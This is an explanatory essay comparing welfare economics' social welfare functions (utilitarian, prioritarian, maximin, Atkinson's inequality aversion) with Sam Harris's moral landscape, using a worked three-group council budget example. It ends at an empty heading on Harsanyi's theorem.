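# Economics as a Source of Methods for Moral Decisions under Uncertainty and in Complex Societies

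## The question, and the ideas from economics it needs

In normative economics, economists judge whether one policy or institution is better than another, rather than predict what it will do. Its oldest part, welfare economics, shares with moral philosophy the question of how to do the most good for many people with limited resources. For example, a city council with a fixed sum to spend next year can cut a business tax or open clinics in the poorest districts, but not both. Each choice helps different people, and some choices leave somebody worse off than today.

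One answer is that the council should pick whatever produces the most well-being. The writer Sam Harris pictures morality as a landscape whose heights are levels of well-being, and on his view the council should look for the highest point it can reach. Economists have studied how to carry out such a search for much longer than Harris has, and many of them doubt that it can be done. Social choice theory is the study of how to get from many people's preferences to one decision. In his Nobel lecture, Amartya Sen (1999) said the field is motivated by the question of how anybody can reach sound judgements about a whole society when its members differ so much in what they want and what they suffer. Most working economists make such judgements without considering this question. In *Economics as a moral science*, Anthony Atkinson (2009) complained that they assume either that everyone's interests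 coincide or that everyone accepts utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

### Three groups, three policies

Suppose the town has three equal-sized groups, the well-off, the middling and the poor, and the council has narrowed its choice to three policies. The figures below give the well-being of a typical member of each group today and under each policy.

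| Group | Now | Policy P | Policy Q | Policy R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-off | 9 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Middling | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Poor | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Policy P could be the tax cut, which gives the well-off 3 and leaves everyone else as they were. Under policy Q, the well-off lose 1, the middling gain 1 and the poor gain 2. Policy R brings everyone to 6, so the well-off lose 3, the poor gain 4 and the middling stay the same.

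Well-being here means how well a person's life goes. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether it consists of satisfied preferences, feelings, or capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be. The arithmetic is the same on any of these views. It is harder to settle what sort of numbers represent well-being.

### What the numbers can mean

Economists call a number that represents a person's preferences or well-being a utility. The bottom row of the table gives the poor a utility of 2 now, 2 under P, 4 under Q and 6 under R. If the row is ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters. The poor like R best, then Q, and are indifferent between P and no change, so the numbers 1, 1, 2 and 50 would carry the same information. If the row is cardinal, the size of the gaps matters too, so moving the poor from Q to R does them as much good as moving them from P to Q.

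An observer can get an ordinal scale of people's preferences by watching what they choose, and for much of the twentieth century many economists thought no one could get more than that. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, trace the adoption of this view to John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen, who in 1934 credited Vilfredo Pareto with a positive proof that people's conduct allows an observer to construct a scale of preferences but does not pick out one of the many utility functions that fit it.

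Cardinal utility came back in the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann, working with the economist Oskar Morgenstern on a book about games, proposed measuring how much a person wants something by the risk they will take to get it. Ken Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, compares the procedure to marking a scale on a thermometer. We assign 100 and 0 to two extreme outcomes, one better and one worse than anything under discussion, like the boiling and freezing points of water. To find a person's utility for something in between, we offer a lottery ticket that wins the best outcome or else gives the worst, and raise the chance of winning until the person is indifferent between the ticket and the thing. If that happens at 75 per cent, the thing's utility is 75. If we mark the extremes 212 and 32 instead, its utility is 167, just as 75 degrees Celsius is 167 Fahrenheit. The choice of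 zero and unit is arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are the same on every such scale.

This construction depends on expected utility, the average of an option's possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. If policy Q had a three-in-four chance of raising the poor to 4 and a one-in-four chance of leaving them at 2, its expected utility for them would be 3.5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who chooses among risky options consistently, in a sense defined by their axioms, behaves as if maximising the expected value of some quantity, which they called utility. Utility in this sense describes a person's choices, and whether it also measures how well their life goes is a further question. Binmore reports that Sen refused to count John Harsanyi, the economist who built a defence of utilitarianism on this theory, as a utilitarian at all, because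 Harsanyi's utilities were of this kind. Real people are also not all that consistent. According to Binmore, the theory does not predict the behaviour of laboratory subjects very well, though it does as well as any comparable rival.

Every comparison so far has been within one row. The council needs to compare down the columns, which requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person is better off than another or gains more than another loses. Von Neumann's method measures each person's utility on a separate scale. Binmore likens these scales to thermometers in different rooms, which may not be marked in the same degrees. If we add up the columns as they stand, P beats R by 20 to 18. But the theory leaves the unit on each scale free, so we can multiply the whole bottom row by ten. R then beats P by 72 to 38, although nobody's life or choices have changed. Anyone who adds utilities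 across people has therefore already decided, openly or not, how one person's unit compares with another's.

Comparisons vary in strength. A person could be confident that the poor are worse off than the middling, which is a comparison of levels, and still have no idea whether R does the poor more good than it does the well-off harm. The second judgment compares gains with losses, here 4 against 3.

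### A test that avoids comparing people

The Pareto test needs neither kind of comparison. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Compared with the present state, P is the only Pareto improvement on the list. The well-off go from 9 to 12, and the other two groups keep what they have. Q and R fail the test because the well-off drop to 8 under Q and to 6 under R. Multiplying a row by ten doesn't change this result, because the test only compares each group with itself.

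According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most welfare economists assume that there is no meaningful way to compare degrees of satisfaction across people, so they rely on Pareto optimality. An arrangement is Pareto optimal when nobody can do better without somebody doing worse, which can be judged without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

The drawback appears when the council compares the policies with each other. The well-off prefer P to Q, and the other two groups prefer Q to P. The well-off prefer P to R, the poor prefer R to P, and the middling have no preference. The well-off and the middling prefer Q to R, and the poor prefer R to Q. Switching from any of these policies to another makes somebody worse off, so the test ranks none of the three above another. All three are Pareto optimal within this list, so the test rules out only the present state, which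 the council was already trying to leave.

In the Tanner Lectures, Sen calls this kind of ranking a dominance partial ordering. One option ranks above another if it has more of some valued thing and no less of any. The ordering is partial because it leaves many pairs unranked. Marc Fleurbaey writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* that most changes in public policy hurt some groups for the benefit of others, and that the Pareto principle generally does not rank such changes. P passes the test, but all of its benefit goes to the people who started with the most, and the gap between top and bottom widens from 7 to 10. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself might object even to P.

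### Objectives, options and constraints

To rank P, Q and R, the council needs a social welfare function, a formula that combines every individual's well-being into one ranking of outcomes for the whole group. Economists write it W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where x is a possible state of society and Uᵢ(x) is the utility of person i in that state. The notation goes back to Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947. One such function adds up everyone's utility with equal weights, another counts only the utility of the worst-off person, and a continuous range of functions lies between them. Choosing W is an ethical judgment, so two people who agree on every figure in the table can still disagree about W.

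Once somebody has specified W, the remaining task is an optimisation problem with three parts. The objective is the quantity to maximise, here W. The options are the things the chooser could do. The constraints are the limits on those options, such as the size of the budget.

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the Irish economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth illustrated this sort of reasoning with a problem about fuel, which he meant as a model for distributing goods among people. Someone has a fixed quantity of fuel to divide among engines of differing efficiency and wants to produce as much energy as possible. One engine is more efficient than another if it produces more energy from the same quantity of fuel, whatever that quantity is. Should the more efficient engine get more fuel?

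A more efficient engine should not always get more fuel. Edgeworth gives no figures, but some invented ones show why. Engine A yields 10 units of energy from one load of fuel, 11 from two and 12 from three. Engine B yields 6, 10 and 11. A is more efficient at every quantity, but the best way to share three loads is to give one to A and two to B, which yields 20 units. Giving two to A and one to B yields only 17, because a second load adds 4 units in B and only 1 in A. The best plan sends each load to the engine where it will add the most energy.

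That step-by-step method works here because each engine's returns diminish. It can fail when returns don't diminish. Suppose a clinic costs five million to open and is useless until it opens. If a council that spends its whole budget on buses shifts one million to the clinic, it gets fewer buses and still no clinic, so it shifts the money back. Shifting all five million might have been much better, but the council can't discover this by trying one small step at a time. The all-buses budget is a local optimum, which means it is better than every option close to it. The global optimum is better than every other option, but it may be very different from the current budget, and small steps towards it may make things worse at first.

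### From moral philosophy to a calculus

Political economy began as part of a course on moral philosophy. Adam Smith took the chair of moral philosophy at Glasgow in 1752, and AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith as Moral Philosopher* (2017) describes the four parts of his course: natural theology, ethics, justice, and what Smith called "expediency". The lectures on ethics grew into *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), and those on expediency into *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith also hoped to write a book on law and justice, but never finished it.

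The idea of maximising came into economics not from Smith but from Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer who made the greatest happiness the standard for laws. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham told legislators that they had to know the value of pleasures and pains because these were the instruments they worked with. He wrote that the value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Bentham also saw that each further bit of wealth adds less happiness than the one before, the same diminishing return as with the engines, and concluded that more equal shares of wealth tend to mean more happiness in total. He was more open than some of his successors about the difficulty of adding up different people's happiness. Binmore quotes him comparing it to adding apples to pears, and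 calling the additivity of happiness a "fictitious postulatum", something to assume without proof.

Edgeworth put these ideas into mathematical form. *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879) opens by stating the moral question as a problem of finding the distribution of means and of labour, and the quality and number of the population, that will bring the greatest possible happiness. *Mathematical Psychics* takes as its unit of happiness the smallest increment of pleasure a person can notice. Pleasure has an intensity and a duration, and for moral purposes a third dimension, the number of people who feel it. Edgeworth thought a census could measure the number of people and a clock the duration, but admitted that intensity was awkward to measure. He argued that it was enough to be able to tell a greater mass of happiness from a lesser one. He also wrote that comparing one person's happiness with another's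 "can no longer be shirked" if there is to be any systematic morality.

How much turned on those comparisons is plain from Edgeworth's first book, of 1877, which Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reconstructs. There the pleasure of a being s is

π = k ( f(y) − f(β) ),

where y is the stimulus the being receives (in effect, its share of resources), β is the threshold below which it feels no pleasure, f is a function that rises ever more slowly, and k is the being's capacity for pleasure. The task is to share out a fixed total of y so that the sum of all the π is as large as possible. Take f to be the logarithm, as in the law of sensation that Gustav Fechner, the German founder of psychophysics, had proposed. Two beings with equal k and 12 units between them should get 6 each. If one has twice the capacity of the other, the best split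 is 8 and 4. The sum-maximiser gives more to whoever makes more pleasure out of it.

Edgeworth then ranked capacities by place in "the order of evolution". Mr. Pongo, a gorilla famous at the time, was not to count for one, and the cultivated man had the advantage over the pauper. An earlier historian, Peter Newman, thought Edgeworth had added a Darwinian ideology to a neutral framework; Baccini argues that the hierarchy was part of the framework from the start. The algebra partly supports Newman, since setting every k equal brings back equal shares. But Edgeworth had no way to measure k, and used the social ranks of Victorian England instead. A century earlier, Smith had attributed the difference between a philosopher and a street porter mostly to habit, custom and education.

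Ten years before *Mathematical Psychics*, the English economist William Stanley Jevons had already written, in a passage Levy and Peart reprint, that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but that nobody could ever discover the difference if the ratio were the same for everything.

### Four charges of futility

Jevons's doubt is an early version of one of four objections that critics have since brought against the project of maximising the general good. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others, so a critic can accept every figure in the council's table and still think the exercise hopeless.

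1. Well-being cannot be measured and compared. The 9 of the well-off and the 2 of the poor are then readings from different thermometers, and nobody can tell whether R does more good than harm.

2. Well-being cannot be combined. Even with sound, comparable figures for each group, no acceptable formula would turn them into a single ranking of P, Q and R.

3. Nobody is there to do the maximising. A society is not a person with a purpose of its own, and the council consists of people with theirs.

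4. Nobody knows enough to do it. The council cannot foresee what P, Q and R would bring about in a society of any complexity, and has no way of finding out whether some policy missing from its list would beat all three.

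## Sam Harris's moral landscape: morality as the search for greater well-being

Sam Harris is an American writer with a doctorate in neuroscience who first became known for his attacks on religion. In *The Moral Landscape: How Science Can Determine Human Values* (2010), he argues that moral questions can have right answers, as questions about biology can. He argues against both believers who take their morality from God and secular people who think moral judgments are matters of taste or culture. Harris thinks that a highest level of well-being exists and that people can work out how to move towards it.

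### From experience to moral truth

Harris argues that nothing could be good or bad in a universe of rock and gas with no minds in it, because nothing there could go well or badly for anyone. On his view, whatever people call good or evil matters because of what it does, or could do, to the experience of some creature that can feel. Harris defends this claim by asking for exceptions. In *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, Harris (2014) considers gender equality, respect for authority, courage and intellectual honesty as candidates. Either these make a difference to the minds involved or they don't, and if they don't, he can't see why anyone would care about them.

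Harris treats rival moral theories the same way. Immanuel Kant told people to act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Harris says nobody would defend that principle if it reliably made everyone miserable, and that the same goes for virtues such as honesty and generosity. He thinks defenders of duty and virtue already assume that these have good consequences.

Some lives also go better than others. Bill Meacham's review *The Moral Landscape*, in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, quotes a pair of lives that Harris asks his readers to compare. One belongs to an illiterate, homeless woman who has just seen soldiers rape and murder her seven-year-old daughter. The other is about as fortunate as a life can be. The difference has causes, because what a person experiences depends on the state of her brain and the world around her, and both obey the laws of nature. So it is a matter of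 fact which laws, customs and habits make lives go better, and a person or a whole culture can be wrong about it. Harris's usual example of such a culture is the Taliban. Whether the town council's clinic would leave people in the poorest district better off in five years is also a matter of fact, whatever the council believes.

Harris uses the word "science" very broadly. In his view, a plumber who pressure-tests a pipe to find a leak is running an experiment, and a research grant would not make it more scientific. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The Facts Fetish*, found this usage misleading because it covers all empirical knowledge of the world.

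Few people would deny that lives differ in quality, or that brains, diseases and incomes explain much of the difference. Harris's controversial claim is that moral truths are just truths about well-being. In *15 Years On*, a retrospective on the book, Ragnar van der Merwe (2025) cites the philosopher Mark Warren, who calls this claim the argument's Achilles' heel because no observation supports it. Harris accepts that he is arguing from first principles here. He has said he would be refuted by a source of value that has nothing to do with the well-being of conscious creatures, or by proof that well-being does not depend on the brain.

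### Peaks, valleys and the worst possible misery

Harris then asks us to imagine a landscape in which each point is a way things could be for conscious creatures, and the height of the point is their well-being. Changing a law or a habit moves a society across this landscape, and Harris calls ethics "a navigation problem".

The lowest point on the landscape is "the worst possible misery for everyone". In *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, Harris (2011) treats the badness of this state as foundational. He compares calling it bad to calling a self-contradictory argument illogical, and thinks anyone who disagrees has stopped making sense. If we grant this, every other point is higher, and moves can lead away from the lowest point or back toward it. Nagel severely criticized the book as a whole but agreed with Harris here, finding it as obvious that a world of maximal misery is worse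 than a world of happiness as that elephants are larger than mice.

The moral landscape may have many peaks, so two societies with very different customs could reach the same level of well-being. Harris even allows for disputes that nobody can settle, in which one person wants to take society to one peak and another prefers a different one. He doesn't think this supports relativism, because the landscape has far more low ground than peaks and most moral disputes are not between two peaks. He also doubts that human beings have peaks so far apart. He thinks that if each of us could sample every possible experience and remember them all perfectly, we would come to much the same view of what is best.

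Harris therefore differs sharply from economists who infer a person's utility from her choices. He thinks preferences can be mistaken, because people don't know what they are missing. He imagines a near-perfect civilisation in which a few psychopaths still want to torture their neighbours, until scientists painlessly deliver a "firmware update" to everyone's brain. Afterwards the psychopaths see that they were wrong. An economist who counts satisfied preferences would have to decide whether to use the preferences people had before the update or after it. Harris thinks neither set can settle whether the update was a good idea, because that depends on which life is better.

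Harris also distinguishes between answers in principle and answers in practice. A lawn has a definite number of blades of grass even though nobody will count them, and Harris argues that a moral question can likewise have a true answer that nobody can find. His theory is therefore not refuted by the fact that nobody can calculate everything a tax cut will do to the people of a town. That fact does limit how much the theory can help a council that has to vote on one.

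### Does Harris assume what he claims to prove?

The philosopher David Hume is usually cited for the rule that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. Russell Blackford (2010), in a *Book review* that warmly recommended Harris's book, argued that Harris gets round this rule no better than anyone else. Blackford wrote that if we take the well-being of conscious creatures as our basic value, much else may follow, but the basic value is not an empirical finding.

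Harris answered with an analogy to medicine. No experiment shows that health is good. Health is hard to define, its definition keeps changing, and it has no single unit. Some people don't care about their health or hold absurd beliefs about it. Yet nobody concludes that medicine is unscientific, so Harris argued that the same points can't rule out a science of morality. He added that science as a whole takes some values for granted, such as respect for evidence and logic. In "Morality, Health, and Science", a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll called the analogy a good one because it has exactly the same flaw as the claim about morality. Biologists can predict what a drug will do to a patient, but her wish to get well is not a finding of biology.

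In August 2013 Harris invited anyone who thought him mistaken to prove it in under 1,000 words. The best essay would win $2,000, and an essay that changed his mind would win $20,000 and a public recantation. Blackford judged well over 400 entries. The winner was Ryan Born, who had taught philosophy at Georgia State University, and Harris (2014) published his essay in *The Moral Landscape Challenge*.

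Born accepted that every science presupposes some values, such as respect for logic and evidence. But he argued that those values do not determine which theories will win, whereas Harris's do. Harris assumes from the start that only well-being is good in itself and that the right act is the one that produces the most of it. Moral philosophers dispute both claims. Born also thought the comparison with medicine failed. A medicine that did not aim at health is hard to conceive of, but people can and do build theories of morality on something other than well-being. If there is a moral reality to discover, a science of morality should have to work out the correct theory of it, as physicists have to work out theirs.

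Harris replied that no science justifies its own tools, since physicists can't prove by physics that logic is valid. He said his axiom settles less than Born supposed, because it leaves countless peaks on the moral landscape still to find. He also saw no need for a separate "ought". For him, "You shouldn't lie" is another way of saying that lying complicates lives, ruins reputations and undermines trust. If readers accept that moral truths exist but don't want to call the search for them science, he regards that as a choice of words. This last point concedes much of what Born asked for, since Born complained that the foundations come from philosophy, and Harris's "science" is wide enough to include philosophy.

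Blackford's harder case is a woman he calls Alice, who knows that one action would produce more well-being overall but prefers another that is better for her child. "What is that to me?" she asks, and Blackford can't find any mistake in her reasoning. Harris agrees that she is under no obligation, and says he too buys his daughter birthday presents while other girls suffer for lack of the money. But it would plainly be better if he could buy the present and also cure another child's cancer at no extra cost, and he thinks we can only say so by appealing to everyone's well-being.

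A council is in an easier position than Alice because its purpose is to look after the town. Once its members agree that what matters is how residents' lives go, they can accept all of Born's essay and still work on the budget.

### Does well-being have a metric?

Another of Blackford's objections still applies despite that agreement. Anyone who says that one policy yields more well-being than another assumes that well-being can be placed on a scale. In *The measurement, or metric, problem* (2011), posted on his blog under the name Metamagician3000, Blackford contrasted two reasons why we might be unable to put a number on something. With grains of sand on a beach, we lack only a practical method of counting. But "well-being" may be a placeholder for several things, such as pleasure, satisfied preferences and the ability to do things, which rational people may weigh differently. In that case,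 some comparisons have no correct answer.

He turned the health analogy against Harris. If two patients have the same illness, and only one accepts a treatment that would ease their pain but shorten their lives, nobody says that one has maximised health and the other has blundered. Harris had already conceded something similar, writing that if being able to jump high always made people less flexible, doctors who treat basketball players might disagree with doctors who treat yoga students. He called such differences very small deviations from a common standard that certainly rules out smallpox.

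Carroll complained that he doesn't know what a unit of well-being is, and Harris replied that nobody knows what a unit of depression is either. Harris's reply is stronger, because to find the highest of several points we only need to know which of any two is higher, and an ordinal ranking gives us that without units. But the ranking has to be complete, and Blackford's example of the patients suggests that it has gaps. Doctors can deal with a gap by letting the patient choose, but a council can't, because the people it would have to ask are the ones who disagree. How well anyone can measure well-being in practice is a separate, empirical question.

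### Is it utilitarianism again?

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, reviewing the book in the *New York Times*, thought that Harris's position was very like utilitarianism and that Harris had pushed its familiar problems aside. Harris replied that he could not find a substantive point in the review that the book hadn't already addressed. He does address several of the problems, some more convincingly than others.

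Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters" that gain far more well-being from eating us than we lose by being eaten. They are an extreme case of Edgeworth's beings with unequal capacities for pleasure. Under Edgeworth's formula, a being with 99 times the capacity of its neighbour would get 11.88 of the 12 units. According to van der Merwe, Harris accepts that we ought to let the monsters eat us, but adds that such cases have little bearing on life on Earth.

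Another is Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". Suppose that in one world a thousand people live at a well-being of 90 each, for a total of 90,000. In a second world, a hundred thousand people have lives barely worth living, at 1 each, for a total of 100,000. If we maximise the total, we should prefer the second world. Maximising the average avoids this, but then we should prefer a world with one person at 91 to a world with a thousand people at 90.

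Harris compares Parfit's puzzles to Zeno's ancient argument that nobody can reach the coffeepot, because they must first go half the way, then half of what remains, and so on for ever. Mathematicians eventually learned to sum the series. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people could see that they reached the coffeepot and therefore knew Zeno was wrong before they could find his mistake. Nobody can check in a similar way which of Parfit's worlds is better. Harris falls back on the extremes, where universal misery is certainly worse than the greatest possible happiness, as utilitarians and most of their opponents agree.

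Nozick's other thought experiment challenges the basis of Harris's argument. An "experience machine" would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. Many people say they would not plug in for life. If they are right, they value something besides experience, namely contact with the real world, and this is the exception Harris asked for. Van der Merwe notes with some surprise that Harris never discusses the machine. Other defenders of pleasure reply that the electrodes put people off, and they cite research in which people choose to plug in when the description is less gruesome.

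### Fifteen years later

Van der Merwe reports that professional philosophers have mostly dismissed the book as amateurish and that he could find only one sympathetic academic review. He lists seven problems that Harris left open, including how to ground utilitarianism, how to reconcile self-interest with the interest of the group, and how to define and measure utility. He then looks for answers in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), in which Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend a similar theory.

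Some of the problems affect every moral theory. Any first principle rests on intuition at some point, and any theory needs an account of how much people may favour themselves. On measurement, de Lazari-Radek and Singer do a little better than Harris. They define pleasure as desirable consciousness and suggest measuring it by combining brain data with people's reports of whether they want an experience to continue. Nobody has yet turned this into a working method. Singer admits that he doesn't know whether $100,000 would do more good by slowing climate change or by restoring sight to a thousand blind people, though like Harris he insists that an answer exists.

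Van der Merwe concludes that Harris failed to show that science determines values. He proposes instead that if we want to maximise well-being, and if well-being comes down to measurable brain states, then future neuroscience could strongly inform our moral decisions. He calls this more modest claim quite reasonable, and it is close to what welfare economists usually assume.

He also thinks the idea of a landscape might be worth keeping, since it allows for different ways of flourishing and could in principle be quantified. Most critics did not challenge it, but Marc Champagne objected that Harris assumes the high and low ground is already marked before anyone explores it.

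### The council consults the map

The town's three policies, like its present state, are all well above universal misery. Harris can say that a better answer may exist among them, whether or not the council finds it, and that P, the only Pareto improvement on the list, is better than today. His own most persuasive examples are Pareto improvements too. One is the birthday present that also cures a stranger's cancer, and another is a button that would make every person on Earth more creative, compassionate and fulfilled, with no bad effects.

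The council still has to choose between P, Q and R, which the Pareto test doesn't rank. If height is the total well-being of the three groups, the present state is at 17, P at 20, Q at 19 and R at 18, so P is the summit. If height is the well-being of the worst-off group, the present state and P are both at 2, Q is at 4 and R is at 6, so R is the summit. We can't use the premise about the worst possible misery to choose between these two maps, because a state in which everyone suffers as much as possible is at the bottom of both. The case of several equal peaks doesn't apply either, because each map has a single highest policy.

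Harris might reply that the council's figures leave out some consequences. He holds that fairness is "a felt experience", and P widens the gap between top and bottom, so resentment at P would lower people's well-being. That is a good reason to check the figures. But even if they already include this resentment and everything else anyone will ever feel, two councillors can still disagree about whether the 4 that the poor gain under R outweighs the 3 that the well-off lose. Harris blames persistent disagreement on incomplete information and loose terms, but in this case the information is complete.

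In his report on the Challenge, Blackford asked whether accepting that universal agony is bad commits us to maximising total, or perhaps average, well-being, and whether anyone could rank all the situations in between. Harris replied that collective well-being is a difficult question and that the well-being of the whole group is the only standard for judging outcomes. He did not say how to compute it from the well-being of the members. Three years earlier, someone had asked him how to trade off different types of well-being, such as the suffering of animals against the enjoyment of people who eat them. His answer appears in *Harris responds to Blackford* (2011) on Why Evolution Is True, the blog of the biologist Jerry Coyne. He said that some such questions might have clear answers and others might be impossible to resolve, and added, "But this is not my problem."

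That answer is enough for Harris's aim of showing that moral truths exist, but it doesn't solve the council's problem. In *Sam Harris and the Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014), published on Why Evolution Is True, Coyne wanted to add John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", under which people choose the rules before they know whether they will be billionaires or poor farmers. Coyne meant it as an answer to the is–ought objection, but it would also provide a way to weigh one group against another, which Harris's theory lacks.

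Harris describes two parts of an optimisation problem. The options are all the possible states of conscious creatures, and the constraints are the laws of nature. However, he specifies the objective only at its lowest point. Economists have written complete objectives since Bentham's successors began using algebra, and the council could quickly compute an answer with any one of them.

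## Welfare economists: state the values, then compute the best policy

Harris never said how the well-being of many people combines into one height, and economists have long argued about whether it is their job to answer that question. In 1932 Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, wrote that economics deals with facts and ethics with obligations, and that the two should be kept separate. Paul Samuelson conceded in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) that nobody can verify an ethical conclusion the way scientists verify a hypothesis. But he called it "a legitimate exercise of economic analysis" to examine what various value judgments imply, and added that the theorist need not share them (quoted in part by Atkinson and more fully in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

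On this division of labour, the council states its values and the economist works out which policy they favour. Philippe Mongin calls this kind of position "weak neutrality" in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* and describes it as common in welfare economics. It lies between the view that normative economics is illegitimate and the view that values run through all of social science. Mongin rejects both views, but he would give normative economics rather more room than weak neutrality does.

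### One function, any values

Abram Bergson proposed the social welfare function to keep the Pareto test and also rank the pairs that the test leaves unranked. It does this as long as its value, W, goes up whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. He and Samuelson left the rest of its shape open, and Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, defend the function against the common belief that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem had refuted it. But they agree that it was useless for making policy, because a council can't use it to rank anything beyond what the Pareto test ranks until it has chosen a particular shape.

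Most of the debate concerns three shapes. If w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are the well-being of the n people in the town, they are:

- the utilitarian sum, W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
- the prioritarian sum, W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where g is concave, meaning that it rises ever more slowly
- maximin, W = min(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ), the well-being of the worst-off person.

The square root is an example of a concave function. When one person's well-being rises from 2 to 4, its square root rises by 0.59, but when another's rises from 10 to 12, the square root rises by only 0.30. Prioritarians think the first gain does more good, although the two people benefit equally. The table applies the three formulas to the council's figures, counting one typical member of each group.

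| Formula | Now | Policy P | Policy Q | Policy R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Sum of square roots | 6.86 | 7.33 | 7.47 | 7.35 |
| Worst-off | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

As before, P has the largest sum and R has the highest level for the worst-off. Q has the largest sum of square roots, so three councillors who accept the same figures could each vote for a different option.

Atkinson illustrates the difference between disagreements about values and disagreements about facts with a French 2 per cent tax on fish, which was meant to compensate fishermen for higher diesel prices. One critic might say the tax will fail because the fishermen will end up paying it themselves. Another might say fishermen have no special claim to compensation. Evidence about fish prices could change the first critic's mind, but not the second's.

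As the bottom row shows, maximin rates P no better than the present state, because the poor are at 2 in both, even though P helps some people and harms nobody. A common fix is to break ties by comparing the next worst-off, and then the next. The middling are at 6 in both cases, but the well-off are at 12 under P and 9 now, so P wins.

Economists often call maximin Rawlsian, after John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Atkinson admits that economists, himself included, grossly simplified Rawls. Rawls cared about the distribution of what he called primary goods, not of individual welfare, and he put basic liberties ahead of both.

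### How much should inequality count?

The square root is only one of many concave functions. A widely used family, which the economist Anthony Atkinson popularised in 1970, is

W = (w₁^(1−γ) + w₂^(1−γ) + … + wₙ^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ),

with logarithms replacing the powers when γ equals 1. The number γ measures inequality aversion. At 0 the formula is the utilitarian sum, at 0.5 it ranks policies by the sum of square roots, and as γ grows without limit it approaches maximin. On the council's figures, P comes first while γ is below about 0.3, Q comes first from there to about 1.3, and R comes first above that.

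A councillor can estimate her own γ by thinking about transfers. Suppose one resident is at 8 and another at 4, and she can move a little from the first to the second, but some of it will be lost on the way. Her γ is 1 if she would accept losing up to half, and 2 if she would accept losing up to three-quarters. If she would accept no loss, her γ is 0 and she is a utilitarian.

This approach can also measure the loss from inequality, by finding the equal distribution that gives the same W as an unequal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this method to Serge-Christophe Kolm as well as to Atkinson. With square roots, policy P has an average of 6.67 but is only as good as a town where everybody is at 5.97, so its inequality is as bad as losing about 10 per cent of total well-being. Q has a lower average, 6.33, but is as good as a town where everybody is at 6.21, so its inequality is as bad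 as losing only 2 per cent.

Prioritarians can accept this arithmetic without thinking that inequality is bad in itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who named the view, held that the badly off should have priority because of how badly off they are, not because others have more. If a fourth policy reduced everyone to 2, someone who values equality for its own sake would have to see some good in it because it removes the gap, but a prioritarian would see none because it helps nobody.

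Inequality of well-being is easy to confuse with inequality of income. Bentham argued for more equal wealth because extra money adds less to a person's happiness the richer they are, not because he objected to unequal happiness. A prioritarian can accept that argument and also give more weight to gains in well-being for people who are worse off. So when an economist puts extra weight on poor people's incomes, readers can't tell from the formula alone whether the weight reflects a fact about money or a moral view.

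The choice of parameter also matters with real data. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, group people by their parents' income and use a single number to represent how much a planner minds unequal prospects between the groups. In their illustration, a fifth of people have rich parents and a 90 per cent chance of the higher of two incomes, while the rest have a 40 per cent chance. Half the population ends up with each income, so a utilitarian is indifferent between this society and one where everyone has a 50 per cent chance, but a planner who minds unequal prospects prefers the second.

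When they applied the method to Americans born between the 1940s and the 1980s, the ranking of generations changed with the number chosen. Children's incomes depended much more on their parents' incomes for those born in the 1960s than for those born in the 1950s, yet with a low but plausible aversion, welfare did not fall correspondingly. Clear-cut rankings of generations or regions were rare, even when the researchers considered only a small part of the possible range.

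### What the formulas need to know

The three formulas require different information. For maximin, we only need to know who is worse off than whom. The utilitarian sum requires us to compare the sizes of gains and losses, but it doesn't matter where we set zero. If we add 10 to every figure in the council's table, each sum goes up by 30 and P still comes first.

Prioritarians also have to say what life counts as 0 before they can use their formula, and their choice can change which policy it ranks first. After the same change, the sums of square roots are 12.15 for P, 12.11 for Q and 12 for R, so P overtakes Q although nobody's life is any different.

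Marc Fleurbaey, a French economist, has spent much of his career on functions that need less information than any of these. One idea goes back to Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler in 1978. We choose a fixed bundle of goods, say 100 loaves and 100 bus rides a month, and ask Ann and Bob each what fraction of it would suit them exactly as well as what they have now. If Ann says 40 per cent and Bob says 60, we count Ann as worse off and try to raise the lowest fraction.

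This uses only each person's ordering of bundles, with no measure of how strongly anyone feels. Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that it comes close to a function Samuelson sketched, and that theories of fair allocation like this can give content to Bergson's empty formula. But someone still has to choose the bundle. If it contained more bus rides, and Ann cared about buses more than Bob did, the fractions would change, and so might who counts as worse off.

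### Harsanyi's theorem

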